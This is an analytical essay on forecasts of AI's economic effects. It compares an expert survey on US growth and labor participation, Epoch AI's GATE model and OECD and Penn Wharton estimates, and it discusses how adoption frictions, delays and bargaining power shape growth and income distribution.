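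For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete and ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

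Respondents gave overall forecasts and then forecasts for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe AI's abilities, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay the use of those abilities.

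Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table gives each group's median forecast, with its median for the rapid scenario in brackets. Growth is the yearly average over the five years leading up to 2030 or 2050. Labor force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
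|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (3.3%) | 2.5% (3.5%) | 61.0% (59.1%) | 58.3% (55.0%) |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 2.5% (3.7%) | 3.0% (5.3%) | 61.1% (60.0%) | 60.0% (54.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (3.7%) | 2.5% (4.0%) | 62.0% (59.0%) | 58.2% (54.6%) |
| General public | 2.4% (3.5%) | 2.8% (4.5%) | 62.0% (60.6%) | 60.0% (57.7%) |

No group's median forecast comes near explosive growth, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks. To explain why such capable AI would raise growth so little, economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's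 summary of the survey.

The economists' answers to one question give a rough idea of how slow an adoption rate they had in mind. They expected people to use generative AI in 10% of working hours in 2030, or 24% in the rapid scenario, up from about 3% in 2024. If AI could eventually assist with every hour of work, the rapid figure corresponds to an adoption rate λ of about 0.04, slightly below that of AT&T's switch to dial telephones in the 1930s. If AI could assist with only 60% of hours, λ would be about 0.08. Both estimates of λ could be too low, because work that AI takes over completely no longer counts toward working hours.

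The economists' forecasts therefore already include much of the friction that growth models omit. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may also have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. In a separate panel in February 2026, respondents thought rapid progress was more likely, yet their economic forecasts were hardly different. They may have expected adoption to be slow in any case, or they may not have worked through what faster progress would do to the economy.

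### Whether experts disagree about AI or about the economy

Two economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about AI progress or about the economy. Suppose both expect growth of 3.5% if AI progress is rapid and 2.5% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.6% and 2.8%, and they disagree only about AI. If they instead agreed on the chance of rapid progress but one expected higher growth in every scenario, they would disagree only about the economy.

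Karger and colleagues measured both kinds of disagreement. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, pooled the distributions, and divided the total variance into four parts. These are the results for growth in 2030:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
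| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from the uncertainty that individual economists report in their own forecasts. Almost all of the disagreement between economists is about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy. The same is true of labor force participation in 2050, where disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about its ability accounts for 0.2%.

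Some of the 16.1% may reflect disagreement about AI, since two people could picture different abilities under the same scenario label. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of those is likelier counts as disagreement about the economy. The effect of merging them is probably small, because median growth differs by only 0.6 percentage points between the two. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a chance of 17% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. Moving from 17% to 60% changes expected growth by about a quarter of a point, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for disagreement within scenarios.

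Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared 14 published estimates of how much AI would add to yearly growth. They range from Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points in Epoch AI's *GATE* model. Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about adoption or other economic questions.

The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different people. Economists in the survey thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 7% or less and another quarter put it at 20% or more, but that gap changes expected growth by only about 0.1 points. If they had all thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same gap would have changed expected growth by almost four points. The survey therefore explains more about why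 economists disagree with one another than about why they disagree with the builders of models like GATE.

Acemoglu's original calculation, which Misch and colleagues adapted for Europe, shows that neither kind of disagreement can explain the whole range. It assumes that AI can do 20% of tasks and that firms use it for 23% of those, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. The gain would be about 3% if firms used AI for every task it can do, and about 3.5% if AI could do every task but firms still used it for only 23% of them. Changing both assumptions raises it to about 15%, or 1.4% a year. The rest of the gap to GATE's 30% a year comes from investing extra output in more digital workers, which Acemoglu's method leaves out.

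*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), treats the speed of diffusion as a separate dispute from how capable AI will become. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The 69-year gap is longer than the 45-year average adoption lag that Comin and Hobijn found for past technologies. It is a poor estimate of the lag for AI, because answers to such questions can shift by 10 to 15 years with the wording alone. But it shows that people who build AI also distinguish between developing machines that can do human work and putting them to use.

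### What happens when frictions enter GATE

GATE's default run has almost none of these frictions and produces very fast growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and becomes explosive at 50 to 70%.

A further run of the model added three assumptions. To imitate private firms, the planner sees only a tenth of the true effect of research spending. The planner also thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. Workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work. Together, these assumptions lowered growth to 12% a year at the point where AI can do 40% of tasks. Growth still became explosive, but only around full automation.

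Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how little the three additions did. But all of them concern investment or displaced workers, and none affects how soon firms adopt available AI. In every run, digital workers start as soon as someone has trained the AI model and built the chips. The runs include no adoption rate, mark-up, or cost of reorganizing or getting permission. The test is good evidence that investors' doubts and displaced workers would not prevent explosive growth on their own, but it leaves most of the factors in earlier sections untested.

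A modeler can get a rough idea of the missing test by passing GATE's growth rates through the adoption equation. Suppose the economy has long grown by 2% a year, and available technology suddenly starts to grow by 12%, as in the run with additions, or by 23%, the default run's figure for 2027. If output follows technology in use, it grows at these rates:

| Growth of available technology | Adoption rate λ | After 1 year | After 5 years | Long run | Long run, S-curve adoption |
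|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.05 | 2.7% | 5.6% | 12% | 5% |
| 12% | 0.2 | 4.1% | 9.3% | 12% | 12% |
| 23% | 0.05 | 3.6% | 11% | 23% | 5% |
| 23% | 0.2 | 6.5% | 19% | 23% | 20% |

With λ at 0.05, the first year of an AI boom would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. These figures are also upper limits. In GATE, output funds chips and research, so slow adoption would hold back the available technology too.

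### GATE's record so far

Epoch AI does not treat GATE's runs as forecasts, and in the documentation it describes the model's numbers as much less reliable than its general patterns. Potlogea and Ho call the default run's 23% world growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, as not expecting the United States to grow by 30% a year over the next ten years. In the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the odds of 23% world growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Fradkin doubts that the world could build houses, run clinical trials and settle its political problems that fast.

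World growth shows no such jump. It averaged 3.5% in 2024 and 2025, and in July 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Nukta's *Middle East war offsets AI gains as IMF sees slower global growth*. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) describes AI as raising demand in countries in the technology supply chain. That growth comes from building AI, so it is weak evidence of how much other firms gain from using it.

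GATE's investment figure for 2025 is easier to check because the year is over. In the default run, the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $450 billion on capital investment that year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. The planner's figure is more than 50 times as large, and other companies' investment doesn't close the gap. If the planner ignores the benefits of research and has doubts about full automation, initial AI investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far too high.

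Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations for the remaining gap. Investors may expect regulation to block adoption or governments to tax away their profits, both political factors that the model leaves out. The world may also be investing too little. Nobody has tested how much of the gap each explanation accounts for, and investors could instead expect AI to improve more slowly than it does in the model.

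### Forecasts that vary the speed of adoption

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), economists at the OECD, build adoption directly into their calculations. They combine measured effects of AI on individual tasks with each industry's exposure to AI and slow, medium and fast paths of adoption. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, the paper behind their brief, they estimate that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth over ten years in the most exposed countries, such as the United States and Britain. Labor productivity would then be about 4% to 14% higher at the end of the decade. Gains in several other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller, partly because Filippucci and colleagues assume slower adoption there.

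A threefold range is large for a single factor, and wide enough to matter for public finances or wages. But even the fast path stays far below GATE's forecasts, because the estimate of what AI adds to each task is based on the measured effects of existing tools.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, which Cunningham also summarizes, projects limited gains from AI. It assumes that 40 to 50% of workers use AI by the end of the first decade, and projects that AI will raise output by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075, with the largest yearly contribution in 2032. Faster adoption would bring these gains forward without making them much larger. Adoption is therefore a minor detail in forecasts that expect little from AI, although it is one of the most important numbers in forecasts of explosive growth.

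### The factors compared

The next table collects the best available figures from earlier sections. Factors that delay adoption change when the gains arrive, factors that cap it limit how large the gains can get, and factors that redirect it change which tasks AI takes over or who benefits.

| Factor | Effect on speed | Delays, caps or redirects | Best available size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
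| Slow first use by firms | Slower | Delays; caps growth if adoption follows an S-curve | λ of 0.05 to 0.27 | Good, but surveys differ widely |
| Reorganizing work | Slower | Delays | λ of 0.05 to 0.09 for telephones and factory electricity | Strong for past technologies, thin for AI |
| Pay above workers' next best offer | Faster | Redirects automation to well-paid jobs | Automation displaced US workers from jobs paying about 35% more than their next best option | Moderate and indirect |
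| Union contracts and works councils | Slower or faster | Delays; caps where rivals cannot enter | No consistent effect on technology use; US dockworkers' ban on full automation lasts until 2030 | Moderate for robots, thin for AI |
| AI sellers' mark-ups | Slower | Delays; caps under a lasting monopoly | 2 to 7 months for a mark-up of 1.5 | Good on falling prices, weak on mark-ups |
| Dominant firms that use AI | Slower or faster | Redirects gains to leading firms | Unknown | Weak, and mostly from before generative AI |
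| Political blocking | Slower | Caps output if permanent, otherwise delays | Closing 10% of tasks limits the rise in output to between 3-fold and 32-fold | Good that it happens; its size comes from models |
| State capacity | Slower or faster | Delays; makes caps enforceable | More than 4 years to connect a US power project | Good on waiting times, weak on output |
| Expectations | Faster building, sometimes slower use | Delays or brings forward | Unknown share of nearly $700 billion in yearly capital spending | Good that they matter, weak on size |
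| Choice of what to build | Slower or faster | Redirects | US taxes of over 25% on labor and about 5% on software | Moderate on taxes, weak on the effect |

The best evidence is on delays. Economists have measured adoption lags for technologies from the past two centuries, but most estimates of caps on output come from equations with inputs that nobody has measured for AI, such as the share of tasks that laws will still bar it from doing in 2040. Growth forecasts for the next five years are therefore easier to correct for these factors than forecasts of how rich the world could eventually become.

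Mark-ups may affect the forecasts less than public debate suggests, as long as buyers can switch sellers. Reorganization probably matters more, because cheaper AI does little to make an accounts department easier to reorganize.

### Why the delays do not simply add up

It would be wrong to add, say, four years for power, two for reorganization and one for unions, and move the whole forecast back by seven years. Some of the reasons imply a smaller shift and others a larger one.

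Some delays overlap. Suppose a company needs two years to get a permit, a year to reach agreement with its works council and a year to retrain its staff. If it does these one after another, it waits four years. If it does them all at once, it waits two, and halving the time needed to reach agreement with the works council would save nothing. When steps run at the same time, the slowest one determines the total delay, as in the weak-link model.

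Several costs together can delay a firm's switch to AI by more than the sum of the delays each would cause alone. Suppose people and AI can both do a task for $80, and the price of AI halves every year. If using AI adds a cost of $30, the firm switches eight months later, because the price of AI has to fall to $50 first. Two such costs delay the switch by two years, since the price has to fall to $20. Three add up to $90, which is more than the human work costs, so the firm never switches. A modeler who tested each cost separately would find an eight-month delay each time and miss that the three together prevent the switch.

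Many of the estimates also measure the same thing. The American λ of 0.05 and Jones and Tonetti's automation rate both already reflect the effects of managers, licensing laws and contracts. It makes more sense to start from the observed rate and adjust it only for something new, such as a law that has not yet taken effect or AI agents that need less reorganization than chatbots do.

The factors also affect one another. Layoffs can provoke a ban. Mark-ups slow adoption but fund research. When research depends on sales, slower adoption also slows AI progress, as the feedback equation shows. High wages, subsidies and rivalry between states speed adoption, so a model that includes licensing rules but omits these factors would underestimate how fast adoption happens.

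### Disruption without fast growth

Large economic disruption can occur without record growth. In the rapid scenario, the economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year around 2050, which would be high for the United States but not unprecedented. Labor force participation would fall to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall to AI, equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71% in 2023.

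Their forecasts also suggest that owners of capital would gain more than workers. By 2050 the economy is 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast, but the median household's income is only 7% higher. Labor receives 45% of output instead of 50%, so workers' total income is about 13% higher, while other income, mainly from capital, is 38% higher. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it shows that a modest change in growth can come with a large change in how income is divided.

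Bargaining power, ownership and state capacity could alter how income is divided without changing growth much. If pension funds owned a large share of AI companies, or the government taxed their profits and paid the money out, a falling labor share would do less harm. Even slow automation could leave many people worse off where workers have little bargaining power, a few families own most of the capital, and the state cannot collect taxes.

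Slow adoption does help by giving people time. If AI halves the number of jobs in an occupation over 20 years, about 3.4% of the remaining jobs disappear each year. If 10% of workers leave the occupation every year anyway, employers could avoid layoffs and still fill two thirds of their vacancies. If the same change took five years, 13% of the remaining jobs would disappear each year, and employers would have to stop hiring and also lay people off.

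Adoption can also be too fast for society. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a model by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which gradual adoption is best when a technology's harms are uncertain and fall partly on people other than the firms that use it. Under those conditions, a forecast of slower growth could mean a better outcome for society.

But the time that slow adoption provides helps only if someone uses it. Karger and colleagues cite a study of a US program that retrains workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The program shortened unemployment by more than three months on average and raised workers' total earnings by over $18,000. In Karger and colleagues' own survey, 72% of economists supported a retraining program for workers displaced by automation. The median economist expected such a program to raise labor force participation by one percentage point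 by 2030 in the rapid scenario. A state has to find the displaced workers, pay for their courses and keep poor training providers out, so a weak state could waste the extra time.

Delay can make the eventual change more abrupt. Suppose available technology grows by 12% a year and λ is 0.05, and technology in use has settled at 29% of what is available. If a barrier then falls and λ rises to 0.2, technology in use starts growing by 48% a year instead of 12%, as firms catch up on postponed changes. Lifting a restriction in stages, as Utah is doing with AI prescribing, would avoid part of that jump.

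### Whether added frictions can produce any answer

Potlogea and Ho worry that the more bottlenecks modelers add to lower a model's growth forecast, the more they may be forcing it to produce the result they want. A skeptic who thinks growth of 12% is absurd could keep adding bottlenecks until the forecast fell to 3%, and the final figure would depend only on how many the skeptic chose to add.

A skeptic could bias the forecast by setting λ low, but how much depends on the kind of friction. In the basic adoption equation, even a very low λ only lengthens the delay. In the S-curve version, λ is a ceiling on growth, so choosing its value nearly determines the forecast. The choice between the two equations affects the result more than any single number does, so a careful modeler would report both results.

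A model that leaves out a friction still assumes a value for it. A model without an adoption rate in effect assumes that firms adopt everything at once, and one without mark-ups or permits sets μ at 1 and the cost of permission at zero. Nobody believes these values, so a rough estimate, with its uncertainty stated, should usually be better. Models with few frictions also contain arbitrary numbers. Benzell and Fradkin point out that GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated, and they could not tell where that figure came from.

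Potlogea and Ho also note that critics criticize GATE from both sides. Some want slower diffusion and market power in the model, while others want AI that improves itself without more chips. Potlogea and Ho take this as one reason to give the model's results some weight. But errors in opposite directions cancel out only if they are about the same size, and nobody has shown that they are.

A modeler can guard against picking convenient frictions by estimating each one from data other than growth: λ from adoption surveys, c from firms' reorganization budgets, and the share of closed tasks from licensing laws. The modeler should then test the model's predictions against data that weren't used to build it. Sarma and colleagues call for independent institutions that systematically compare influential AI models with what happens. They could start with the economists' forecast that people will use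 AI in 10% of working hours in 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid, because comparing it with actual use could reveal a wrong adoption rate years before GDP does.
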